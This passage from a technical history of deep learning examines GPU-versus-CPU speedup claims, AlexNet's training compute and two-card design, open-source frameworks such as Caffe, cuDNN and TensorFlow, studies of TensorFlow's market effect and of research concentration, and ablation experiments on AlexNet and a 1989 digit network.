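| Krizhevsky | Convolutions only | – | Core 2 Duo, 2.4 GHz | 125–150 |
| Raina and colleagues | Fully connected layers | GTX 280 | Dual-core CPU, 3.16 GHz, tuned matrix library | 13–73 |
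| Raina and colleagues | Layers connected by patches | GTX 280 | Same | 9–10 |
| Strigl and colleagues | Convolutional networks | – | – | 2–24 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | Convolutional networks | GTX 480 and 580 | Core i7-920, compiler-optimised code | 10 to over 60 |

IDSIA used much of the extra speed to train the same network, which took 35 minutes per epoch on the GPU, 100 times from different random starting weights. Repetition mattered because the error on NORB, a dataset of stereo pictures of toy-like objects, ranged from 1.72% to 3.69% between networks that differed only in their starting weights. At about five epochs a run, the 100 runs come to roughly 12 days of GPU time, compared with about two years on the CPU.

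More computing did not always improve accuracy much, however. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, randomly shifting the training images by up to 5% cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3% and made each epoch about a fifth longer. Tripling the number of maps in each layer then made an epoch almost five times longer but cut the error only to 19.5%.

### Was the CPU code any good?

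Lee and fellow engineers at Intel, which sells CPUs, thought the large reported speedups came mostly from comparing a fast GPU with a weak CPU, or tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. They carefully tuned 14 common computing tasks for both a GTX 280 and Intel's four-core Core i7-960. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. It was slower on two tasks and more than 10 times faster on just one. It was 3.9 times faster on matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster on convolution, the two tasks closest to training a network. These timings left out moving data to the card, so real programs would have gained less.

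Academic researchers had similar doubts. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, discussed Intel's results alongside a Georgia Tech paper, *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*.

Krizhevsky's figures show how much a GPU's measured speedup can depend on the CPU code it is compared with. His main routine applied 64 filters to 128 images. Each filter had 192 weights and produced 1,024 outputs per image, so the routine did 1.6 billion multiplications and as many additions. The GPU finished in 13.18 milliseconds, a rate of 244 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The CPU took 125 times as long, a rate of about 2 billion FLOP/s. The CPU was a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo, which has two cores that can each do eight operations per clock cycle, for a peak of about 38 billion FLOP/s. His CPU code therefore reached about 5% of the peak, which is roughly what to expect from a program that uses one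 core and handles one number at a time. If it had reached half the peak, the GPU would have been about 13 times faster.

The 73-fold gain for belief networks has a different weakness. Raina and colleagues used a well-tuned matrix library on the CPU, but when they moved from a layer with 4.2 million connections to one with 37 million, about nine times as many, the CPU took 31 times as long and the GPU only 7.5 times as long. They attribute the larger speed-up to the GPU's better handling of large matrices, but most of the increase came from the CPU taking longer per connection. If the CPU had kept its earlier rate per connection, the GPU's advantage on the larger layer would have been 19-fold instead of 68-fold.

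IDSIA's 60-fold figure is probably somewhat inflated in the same way. The Core i7-920 has four cores, and Cireşan and colleagues describe the CPU version only as "compiler-optimized". If that version ran on a single core, using all four could have cut the speedup to about 15-fold.

Intel's comparison was also biased, because it set a recent CPU against the GTX 280, which was two years old in 2010 and already obsolete, as the blogger mrb pointed out in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*. AlexNet ran on the newer GTX 580. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, measured 1,221 billion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580, about 13 times the 94 billion that Intel's engineers got from the i7-960. Both tests used good code, but the factor is only approximate because the matrices differed and a CPU bought in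 2012 would have narrowed the gap.

HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* quotes Nvidia's reply that tuning code for several CPU cores "remains in the realm of experts", an argument that did not impress HotHardware. Fast GPU code was also hard to write. Cireşan and colleagues call tuning CUDA code by hand very time-consuming and error-prone, and say they settled for code that was fast enough. The first GPU code that Coates and colleagues wrote ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of over a trillion.

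But Nvidia had a point about what researchers faced. A graduate student choosing a machine in 2010 compared the programs he or she could write or borrow, and for that student a 60-fold gain over ordinary CPU code was real. The chips alone account for a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. The rest came from programmers putting more effort into GPU code than into CPU code.

### AlexNet's six days

The earlier estimate of roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for training AlexNet used a rounded count of its connections. Counting layer by layer gives a slightly higher total. The work for one image is the number of outputs in each layer multiplied by the number of products in each output:

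| Layer | Outputs | Products per output | Products per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 223.9 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 149.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112.1 |
| Convolutional 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 74.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
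| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 |

The total is 724 million products, or 1.45 billion FLOP once the additions are included. The backward sweep triples that, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images bring it to

1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The convolutional layers account for 92% of this computation, although the fully connected layers hold nearly all of the network's parameters. AlexNet was therefore well suited to a chip that is good at convolution.

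Training took five to six days, so the two cards together averaged about 10¹² FLOP/s. Each card ran at about 40% of the speed that Coates and colleagues later measured for plain matrix multiplication on an overclocked card of the same model. This is respectable for a complete program that also has to move data, pool outputs and exchange results between cards.

How long one CPU would have taken depends on which speed-up applies:

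| Assumption about the CPU | Time to train AlexNet once |
|---|---|
| 60 times slower than one card | 20 months to 2 years |
| 13 times slower than one card | 4 to 5 months |
| Runs all the time at the 94 billion FLOP/s of Intel's tuned matrix multiplication | 2 months |

The first row, which uses IDSIA's best figure, supports the common view that AlexNet could not have been trained without GPUs. The other rows suggest that a very patient team with excellent CPU code could have trained the network once, but nobody gets such a network right the first time. The Toronto team's main result averaged five networks. At four to five months each, training them would have taken a single CPU about two years, not counting the experiments that led to the final design. A group with 26 well-programmed CPUs could in principle have matched the two GPUs if the machines lost no time exchanging data, but the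 GPUs let three people do the work on one computer.

### Why the network was cut in two

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that the network was too large for one GTX 580, which had 3 gigabytes of memory. At four bytes each, the network's 60 million parameters fill 240 megabytes. Training needs two more numbers for every parameter, its current rate of change and a running average of past changes that smooths the steps, which brings the total to about 720 megabytes. The program also has to keep the output of every neuron until the backward sweep reaches it. With 650,000 neurons and 128 images in a batch, the outputs fill another 330 megabytes, and the matching error rates take as much again. This comes to about 1.4 gigabytes before adding the pooled and rescaled copies of each layer and the code's working space.

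The team put half of the filters on each card. To limit the traffic between them, the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers took input only from maps on the same card, while the third layer and the fully connected layers took input from both. The cards could read each other's memory directly, without going through the rest of the computer.

The split also reduced the amount of arithmetic. A filter in the second layer covered 48 maps instead of 96, so each output needed 1,200 products instead of 2,400. Connecting all the maps in the three restricted layers would have raised the total from 724 million to about 1,135 million products per image. Hardware limits therefore shaped the network's design. The two-card version was also somewhat more accurate than a smaller one that fitted on a single card. The team thought the network's size was limited mainly by memory and by how long they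 were willing to wait for training, and that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

### A thousand machines or three

Researchers could also get more computing power by connecting many ordinary CPUs. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network with over a billion parameters on still frames from YouTube videos, to see whether neurons would come to respond to particular kinds of object without labels. Some did, including one that responded to human faces. The training took a few days on a cluster of 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores, which Coates and colleagues considered beyond the means of most researchers in the field.

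Their own paper, published a year later, repeated parts of the experiment with GPUs. Each of their machines had four GTX 680 gaming cards.

| | Google, 2012 | Repeat with GPUs, 2013 | Larger network, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Parameters | Over 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | A few days | A couple of days | About 3 days |

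The best neuron in the GPU-trained network could tell faces from other pictures with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. Coates and colleagues report the saving in machines, not dollars, but the difference in cost was clearly large, since a university laboratory could buy three servers and 12 gaming cards.

On these numbers, one GPU did the work of more than 1,300 CPU cores, far more than the difference in chip speed can explain. If each of Google's 16,000 cores was as fast as a core of Intel's i7-960, together they could do about 375 trillion FLOP/s at matrix multiplication, compared with about 13 trillion for the 12 GPUs. Google's system therefore had nearly 30 times the GPUs' capacity but took a similar time to do a similar job, so most of its capacity must have been wasted.

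Communication is the likely reason. A neural network with 250 million parameters takes up a gigabyte, which needs at least eight seconds to travel between machines over one-gigabit Ethernet. A GPU computes the weight changes for one image in milliseconds, so a cluster that shares its results often can easily spend more time sending them than computing them. With only three machines there is much less to send, and Coates and colleagues also bought networking hardware with up to 56 times the capacity of that Ethernet link.

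Better code also sped up training. In this kind of network every neuron has its own weights, so the GPU cannot reuse a filter across the image as it does in a convolutional network. Coates and colleagues rearranged the neurons into groups that shared the same input window, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications. This took the main routine from 300 billion to 885 billion FLOP/s, a threefold gain on the same hardware. Other groups had to optimize their own code until Nvidia released cuDNN, a shared library of tuned routines, in 2014.

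The largest network had six times as many parameters, but its best neurons did worse on all three kinds of object tested: 86.5% against 88.2% on faces, 74.5% against 80.2% on upper bodies, and 69.4% against 73.0% on cats. Coates and colleagues concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that cheap computing was enough by itself, but it provides little evidence about networks trained on labels, such as AlexNet.

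### A one-off gain and a steady trend

Switching from a CPU to a GPU speeds up training once, while newer chips of either kind keep making it faster. The peak speeds of three chips give a rough idea of the size of each effect. The signal-processing chip that ran the digit reader in 1989 reached 25 million FLOP/s. Intel's i7-960 reached 94 billion in 2010, which is 3,760 times as fast, or almost 12 doublings in 21 years. The overclocked GTX 580, a GPU, was 13 times as fast as the i7-960, or a little under four doublings.

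Counted in doublings, about three-quarters of the gain since the first digit readers came from steady improvements in ordinary processors, and a quarter came from the switch to graphics chips. But the four doublings from the switch came all at once. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 21 months, CPUs would have needed six or seven more years to catch up with the GTX 580. If the true speedup was 60 times, the switch equalled more than ten years of CPU progress, and if it was Intel's average of 2.5 times, little more than two. The wait might have been longer than these figures imply, because Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that the clock speed of single processors had hit a power limit and that most further growth would have to come from adding cores.

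Graphics chips were also improving quickly. IDSIA's program became two to three times faster when the team moved it from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480, partly because the newer card had a cache that kept recently used numbers close to the cores. For matrix multiplication, the GTX 580 was 3.4 times as fast as the GTX 280, which had come out about two and a half years earlier. But the GTX 680 in the 2013 experiment ran the same multiplication at 1,080 billion FLOP/s, slightly slower than the overclocked GTX 580. These speeds are per card, so price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) rose as fast only if successive cards sold for about the same price.

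The switch to GPUs may help explain why AlexNet arrived several years early, but its successors could not make the same switch again. If hardware contributed to the fall in contest error from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015, it had to be through newer cards, more cards or longer training.

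## Open-source tools: speed, reuse and who took part

After 2012, researchers could train networks faster on the GPUs they already had because better code kept appearing, much of it free. In 2011 a team that wanted to train a convolutional network on a GPU usually wrote its own CUDA routines, but by 2015 a student could do the same by editing a text file. Benchmarks measure the speedup from better code fairly well. It is harder to tell how far free tools opened the field to newcomers. A study of 171,394 computer science papers found a shift toward big firms and leading universities.

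### From CUDA routines to a text file

A team writing its own code in 2011 needed GPU routines for three jobs in each convolutional layer: computing the outputs, working out how the error changed with each input so that this could be passed back to the layer below, and working out how the error changed with each weight. For each job, the programmer had to divide the calculations among threads and get the data to them, and the best way to do this depended on the shape of the layer. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, list 11 settings that define a convolution, such as the filter size and how far the filter moves at each step, and say that code tuned for one range of settings often runs badly in another. According to Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, reproducing a published result could take a researcher or engineer months.

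A framework cuts this work by building networks out of standard parts. Caffe, which Jia and others wrote at Berkeley, has ready-made layers. Each layer has a forward pass, which computes its outputs, and a backward pass, which takes the rates of change from the layer above and computes the rates for the layer's weights and inputs. In the earlier example of two neurons in a chain, the second neuron's backward step used only its own input and weight and the rate that arrived from the error. Layers work the same way, so they can be combined in many arrangements, and running their backward passes from top to bottom gives the rate for every weight.

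The user only has to describe the arrangement. In Caffe the description is a plain text file, and the entry for AlexNet's first layer looks roughly like this:

```
layer {
  type: "Convolution"
  bottom: "data"
  top: "conv1"
  convolution_param { num_output: 96  kernel_size: 11  stride: 4 }
}
```

The entry specifies 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, that move four pixels at a time. "Bottom" is the layer's input and "top" is its output. Caffe calculates the size of every array, reserves the memory and moves the data to and from the GPU. To try filters 7 pixels wide, the user changes one number. A single switch moves the whole network from GPU to CPU, so people without a suitable GPU could at least run a trained network.

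Anyone who invented a new kind of layer for Caffe still had to write both the forward and backward passes. Theano, a Python library, could derive the backward pass from the formula for the forward pass, which is called automatic differentiation. Suppose the error is (wx − t)², where w is a weight, x an input and t the right answer. The library has a rule for the rate of change of each basic operation. Squaring contributes 2(wx − t), subtracting t contributes 1, and multiplying by x contributes x. The chain rule multiplies these together, so the error changes with w at a rate of 2(wx − t)x. The same procedure works for a formula with thousands of operations, where a person would almost certainly make a mistake.

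Some of these tools were older than the deep learning boom. *The history and future prospects of open data and open source software* (2021) dates the first open-source tool made specifically for AI, Torch, to 2002. Jia and colleagues compared the main options in 2014:

| Tool | Main language | Trains networks on a GPU | Supplies trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuda-convnet | C++ | Yes | No |
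| Theano, with Pylearn2 | Python | Yes | No |
| Torch7 | Lua | Yes | No |
| Decaf, Caffe's predecessor | Python | No | Yes |
| OverFeat | Lua | No | Yes |
| Caffe | C++ | Yes | Yes |

They were comparing their own product with its rivals, and they call the list incomplete.

Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet was public from 2012, but for AlexNet he had added support for several GPUs and other features. The Computer History Museum and Google released the 2012 AlexNet source code only in March 2025. Hsu, who first asked Krizhevsky about the code in 2020, says Google owned the rights because it had bought the company founded by the three AlexNet researchers. He says the negotiations took five years. Some programs called "AlexNet" on the code-sharing site GitHub are recreations based on the paper.

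Rivals therefore seem to have caught up without the original program. Nine of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification task beat AlexNet's error rate, and Caffe was so new that few of them, if any, could have used it. Specialists apparently needed only the paper and the general-purpose GPU code already available. Convenient frameworks probably mattered more to people who came later or knew less about GPUs.

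Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. It grew out of DistBelief, an internal project that began in 2011. TensorFlow could run on anything from a phone to a large system with many GPUs, and *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) describes it as more stable and simpler to use than Theano, Caffe or Torch. Facebook employees soon released PyTorch, which brought Torch to Python and became especially popular with deep learning researchers.

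### Trained weights as a starting point

Caffe also came with the weights of networks that Berkeley researchers had already trained, including a version of AlexNet. The simplest way to use such a network was to run new photographs through it and take the outputs of a late layer as a description of each image. An ordinary classifier could then learn from these descriptions, as it had from SIFT features. A laboratory could replace only the hand-designed features and keep the rest of its old system.

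Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train the network on new pictures. The user replaces the last layer, which has one output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with a new one for the new task. The new layer starts from random weights, and the others start from their trained values. R-CNN, which made the large gain in object detection described earlier, used this method. Jia and colleagues also extended their ImageNet network to 10,000 categories, and other work at Berkeley used Caffe's features to recognise photographic styles such as "Vintage" and "Romantic".

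Running a trained network takes little computing time. Jia and colleagues report that Caffe could process more than 40 million images a day on a single K40 or Titan card. They also give the time as about 2.5 milliseconds per image, which comes to only 35 million a day, so at least one of the figures must be imprecise. Even at the slower rate, processing all 1.2 million of the contest's training photographs takes 50 minutes, whereas training AlexNet had taken five to six days on two older cards.

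As with R-CNN, part of this gain came from ImageNet's labels, so it is hard to say how much came from shared software. There is also little evidence from these early years that many groups benefited. Jia and colleagues write that a "large number" of research projects used Caffe in its first six months, but they give no count.

### Faster code on the same card

Chellapilla and colleagues showed in 2006 that a program can turn convolution into one large matrix multiplication by copying every window of the image into a table. The drawback is the table's size. For AlexNet's first layer, it has 363 rows and 3,025 columns, one for each position of the filter. That is 1.1 million numbers per image, about seven times as many as the image contains. For a batch of 128 images, the table would fill about 560 megabytes, nearly a fifth of the memory on a GTX 580.

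Nvidia's library cuDNN avoids this by never storing the whole table. It loads a small block into fast memory on the chip and multiplies it while fetching the next one. Chetlur and colleagues, most of them Nvidia employees, timed five typical layers on a Tesla K40 card. At different batch sizes, cuDNN ran between 1.0 and 1.41 times as fast as Caffe's own routines, and plugging it into Caffe made a standard network 36% faster. It ran between 0.8 and 2.25 times as fast as cuda-convnet2, Krizhevsky's newer library. Krizhevsky's code was tuned for large batches and did poorly with 64 images or fewer, whereas cuDNN kept 86% of its top speed with only 16.

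With cuDNN, users also did not have to retune their own code for new chips. The GTX 980's peak speed was only 15% higher than the K40's (4.95 trillion FLOP/s against 4.29 trillion), but the five layers ran 47% to 85% faster on it with cuDNN. Even then, the GTX 980 reached only 30% to 51% of its peak, so a card's advertised speed was a poor guide to how fast it trained a network.

A further gain came from doing less arithmetic. Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, took up a method that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd had described by 1980. Suppose a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ slides along the numbers d₀, d₁, d₂ and d₃. Calculating its two outputs directly takes six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four:

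m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

The first output is m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and the second is m₂ − m₃ − m₄. If the numbers are 4, 1, 2 and 3 and the weights are 1, 2 and 3, the four products m₁ to m₄ are 2, 9, 1 and −6. The outputs are then 12 and 14, the same as in the direct calculation. The terms that contain only weights add little computation because they can be worked out once and reused at every position.

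The saving is larger in two dimensions. With a 3 by 3 filter, a block of four outputs takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, and a block of 16 outputs takes 36 instead of 144. Larger blocks would save more multiplications, but additions and rounding errors would also grow quickly. Lavin and Gray could accept a little rounding error because convolutional networks need little precision.

In practice, the speedup was smaller than the fourfold saving in multiplications. *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (2018) credits Lavin and Gray with making convolution about twice as fast, but notes that they actually generated their formulas with an older method, Toom-Cook. Winograd convolution became the first choice for fast convolution within a few years, according to Tong and Huang's *Fast Convolution based on Winograd Minimum Filtering* (2021).

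How much a network gained depended on the size of its filters. AlexNet's three layers with 3 by 3 filters account for 46% of its multiplications, so cutting those by a factor of 2.25 would reduce the total by only about a quarter. Networks such as VGG, which used 3 by 3 filters throughout, gained far more.

### Four times faster, or two and a half

In *convnet-benchmarks*, Soumith Chintala timed many of the public libraries on one machine with an Nvidia Titan X card. He ran a batch of 128 images forward and backward through a later variant of AlexNet and averaged ten runs. The table combines results from three editions of the benchmarks, an early one, a later one and one that includes cuDNN's fourth release. The last column multiplies each timing by the roughly 844,000 batches in 90 passes through the contest's training images.

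| Library | Time per batch | Time for 90 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Caffe's own routines | 324 ms | 76 hours |
| cuDNN, release 2 | 231 ms | 54 hours |
| cuda-convnet2 | 177 ms | 41 hours |
| fbfft, from Facebook | 104 ms | 24 hours |
| cuDNN, release 3 | 96 ms | 23 hours |
| Neon, from Nervana | 87 ms | 20 hours |
| cuDNN, release 4, with 16-bit numbers | 71 ms | 17 hours |

A real training run would have taken somewhat longer, because Chintala left out two minor parts of the network and the time to load photographs.

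The same card ran 4.6 times as fast with the fastest library as with the slowest. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 probably explains little of this, since release 3 took 96 milliseconds either way. But using Caffe's own routines as the baseline makes the gain look large, much as untuned CPU code did in the early GPU tests. Switching to the fastest library from cuda-convnet2 gave a 2.5-fold speedup.

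TensorFlow's times fell from 326 milliseconds in the early edition to 81 in the later one, so users could get a fourfold speedup just by installing an update. Chintala warns against using these numbers to rank frameworks. TensorFlow relied on cuDNN for its convolutions, and Caffe could use it too, so the benchmark mostly compares the underlying routines. In April 2016 Chintala proposed a wider set of tests covering seven frameworks, partly to increase competition among them.

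A gain of 2.5 to 4.6 times is large compared with what a new card offered in these years, but most of it came late. At this batch size, cuda-convnet2 was still faster than cuDNN's second release. Lavin and Gray published their method in September 2015, a year after GoogLeNet cut the contest error to 6.66%. Better libraries may have helped some entrants in 2015, but they cannot explain much of the progress before then. They also complicate later estimates of algorithmic progress, because a faster routine shortens training without changing the network.

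### What TensorFlow was worth to firms

When Google made TensorFlow open source, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that "we gain if the industry gets smarter", as the Inquirer's *Google strengthens machine learning efforts to define future services* reports. He expected outside researchers to improve the software. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought Google also wanted to attract developers and recruits. TechCentral's *How TensorFlow move could transform AI* (2015) predicted that AI development would speed up sharply.

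Rock tested whether investors expected other companies to benefit. His reasoning was that a firm which had already spent money on data and AI projects would become more valuable if the people it needed became easier to find. Firms without such projects would gain much less. He counted the AI skills that employees of publicly traded companies listed on LinkedIn and followed the companies every quarter from 2014 to 2017. In outline, his model is

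market value = a × assets + b × education + c × AI skills + d × (AI skills, counted only after the release) + other skills + firm effect + quarter effect

The firm effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a company, and the quarter effect for whatever affects all companies at once. The number of interest is d, the change in the value of AI skills after November 2015. Rock excluded Google because it knew about the release in advance.

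Rock found that, after the release, 1% more AI skills was associated with an extra $7.2 million to $11.2 million of market value, depending on which other factors he controlled for, such as other skills or the firm's earlier market value. There was no notable trend beforehand, and several related skills he tested for comparison showed no similar jump. Revenue did not rise for a given amount of capital and labour, so Rock concludes that investors were pricing in cheaper future talent rather than a benefit firms already enjoyed.

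The size of the effect is uncertain. When Rock simply compared firms that had deep learning talent with firms that had none, the gain was about $14 billion per firm. In his main model, companies that added AI skills tended to lose market value relative to others before the release, and roughly kept pace with them afterwards. That is a real change, but not a large premium for AI skills.

Rock also accepts that he cannot be certain TensorFlow was the cause, because his data are quarterly and other AI news came out in late 2015. New listings of deep learning skills on LinkedIn, Google searches for deep learning and GitHub activity around AI tools all rose at about the same time, which fits his account. But people may add a skill to their profile because it has become fashionable. His results support the idea that free tools were expected to increase the supply of deep learning workers. They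 have little bearing on the fall in contest error, most of which came before TensorFlow was public.

### Who published after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) argue in *The De-democratization of AI* that deep learning left smaller institutions further behind, even though any fall in research costs from cheap GPUs and free code should have helped them catch up. They contrast it with Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, which helped researchers at middle-ranking universities more than those at the top.

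Ahmed and Wahed collected papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI, including the main ones in computer vision, and 47 were in other fields. The researchers treated AlexNet's win as a natural experiment because hardly anyone had foreseen how well GPU-trained networks would do. To estimate what would have happened at each AI conference without that win, they used the 47 others to build an artificial conference that matched the real one's record before 2012. If the real conference later had 60 papers a year from large technology firms and the artificial one had 20, the estimated effect would be 40 papers a year.

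| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year, 2012–2019 |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

A paper with authors from two groups counts once for each group, which matters because most of the firms' gain came from papers written with universities. Papers written only by firms rose by about 8 per conference, and joint papers by 41. Firms' joint papers with the top 50 universities rose about six times as much as those with universities ranked 301 to 500. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51 to 200 also lost ground.

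AI conferences did change around 2012, and two checks support that date. Moving the assumed start of the change to 2009 produced no clear effect in the following years, and software engineering conferences showed no change after 2012. But the losses are measured against a prediction, so lower-ranked universities could have published more papers than before and still have fallen short of it. The comparison also assumes that the boom did not affect the other 47 conferences. If firms moved researchers from those fields into AI, the artificial conferences would have too few firm papers, and the estimated gain would be too large. Both the university rankings and the list of firms date from 2018, so some institutions may have been included partly because they had benefited from AI.

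Ahmed and Wahed attribute the shift in part to unequal access to computing power, which they call the "compute divide", but their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the shift itself. Their direct evidence is a text analysis of the papers, which shows that large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Hiring many deep learning specialists would produce the same pattern whatever hardware a firm owned, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They note that firms also had private datasets.

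The timing also suggests that computing power was not the main barrier at first. AlexNet needed two gaming cards, which almost any computer science department could afford. For large technology firms, the estimated effect was small from 2012 to 2014, grew markedly from 2016 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. The average of 44.5 therefore mostly reflects years after the leap in image recognition. Ahmed and Wahed link the growth to the spread of training on 10 to 100 GPUs between 2014 and 2016, and on specialised chips after that. If they are right, cheap hardware gave small teams a fair chance for a few years, until the leading experiments needed more computing power than a department could buy.

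Later writers have mostly cited the finding without retesting it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) discusses it alongside a proposal for a public computing cloud and shared national datasets in the United States. Ahmed and Wahed themselves suggest that governments may need to provide a research cloud. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to make training more efficient, cites the divide as one reason to do so.

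Research can become more concentrated even when the tools are free. A framework saves researchers in rich and poor laboratories alike months of writing GPU code, but it doesn't pay for a hundred GPUs. Rock counted people who said they had deep learning skills, whereas Ahmed and Wahed counted papers at ten highly selective conferences, so many more people could have learned to train networks while a smaller group produced the best-known research. Neither study compared similar laboratories that took up a framework at different times, which would be necessary to find out whether the tools themselves brought in new researchers.

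## Controlled experiments: which parts of the new networks mattered

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a network, train it again and compare the results to see what that part contributes. Ablations give clearer evidence than contest scores because the test and usually the training data stay the same. The parts of AlexNet that its makers measured separately each improved its results by between a third of a percentage point and about two and a half points. Later experiments found bigger effects. Better training methods could save about as much computing as the switch from CPUs to graphics chips, and deeper networks, which need more computing, performed worse until researchers found a design that could use the extra layers.

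### AlexNet part by part

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, whose filters shrink from 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer to 5 by 5 and then 3 by 3. Three fully connected layers follow, and the network converts the last one's outputs into a probability for each category. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team discusses four unusual features in order of importance, starting with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that computes max(0, x).

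Older networks mostly used S-shaped functions such as tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at each layer, so two neurons in a row with inputs around 3 shrink the gradient about ten-thousandfold, and the weights in earlier layers hardly change. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

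The AlexNet team compared ReLUs with tanh on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% in a sixth of the steps it needed with tanh. The team tuned the step size separately for each, so the comparison seems fair, but the network was much smaller than AlexNet and the size of the effect varied between designs. If the factor of six held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five to six days. Cireşan and colleagues set records on three datasets in 2011 with a version of tanh, so ReLUs were not essential for good results.

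The other measured changes affected accuracy:

| Change | Cut in top-1 error (points) | Cut in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Second card, with twice the filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging guesses over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour changes during training | Over 1 | – |
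| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response normalisation makes neurons at the same position in neighbouring maps compete. It divides each output by

(2 + 0.0001 × sum of squared outputs in five neighbouring maps)^0.75

where the five maps include the neuron's own. An output of 100 falls to about 44 if the other four neurons are silent, and to about 23 if they are all at 100 too. Overlapping pooling takes the largest value in each block of 3 by 3 but moves only two positions at a time, so neighbouring blocks share an edge.

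The gains from the second GPU, the ten crops, response normalisation and overlapping pooling add up to 4 points of top-5 error, half of a single AlexNet's lead over the Tokyo team. If these effects are additive, a network without any of them would still have won comfortably. Using only one GPU would have raised the error to about 19.4%, still low enough to win.

Depth also mattered. Removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points, although each held only about 1% of the network's parameters.

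### Dropout and altered photographs

The team gives no error figures for two methods that may have mattered more than anything in the table. Both reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training images much better than new ones. Overfitting was a serious risk for a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million images.

For each training image, dropout switched off a new random selection of about half the neurons in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers. Because any other neuron could be missing, each one had to learn something useful in many combinations. At test time all the neurons were active and the program halved their outputs, so a neuron with an output of 4 contributed 2, the same as its average contribution during training. The effect is roughly that of averaging a vast number of networks that share their weights.

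Data augmentation means making altered copies of the training images that keep the same label. AlexNet's team cut a random 224 × 224 pixel square out of each 256 × 256 image and sometimes mirrored it. They counted 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, which gives 2,048 variants of each photograph.

The network overfitted substantially when either method was left out. The team writes that without cropping and mirroring it would have had to use a much smaller network. A faster chip would then have been less useful, since there would have been little point in training the largest network it could handle.

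### A 1989 network with later methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network from LeCun's group and tested how much later methods would have improved it. The original network had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on 7,291 handwritten digits, using a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on the CPU of a MacBook Air, roughly 3,000 times faster. An A100, a modern GPU, was slower than the laptop because the network is tiny and trained on one image at a time. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned his blog post into exercises for students.

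The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank images from MNIST, a later set of handwritten digits. His re-creation made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added newer methods one after another:

| Version, each including the changes above it | Passes through the data | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy, a measure of error suited to choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
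| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

With the new error measure, the network labeled every training digit correctly but did slightly worse on the test digits. Overfitting was limiting accuracy, and the two methods that reduce it, augmentation and dropout, removed most of the mistakes. ReLUs alone made no substantial difference in such a small network, and neither did extra training passes with the original method.

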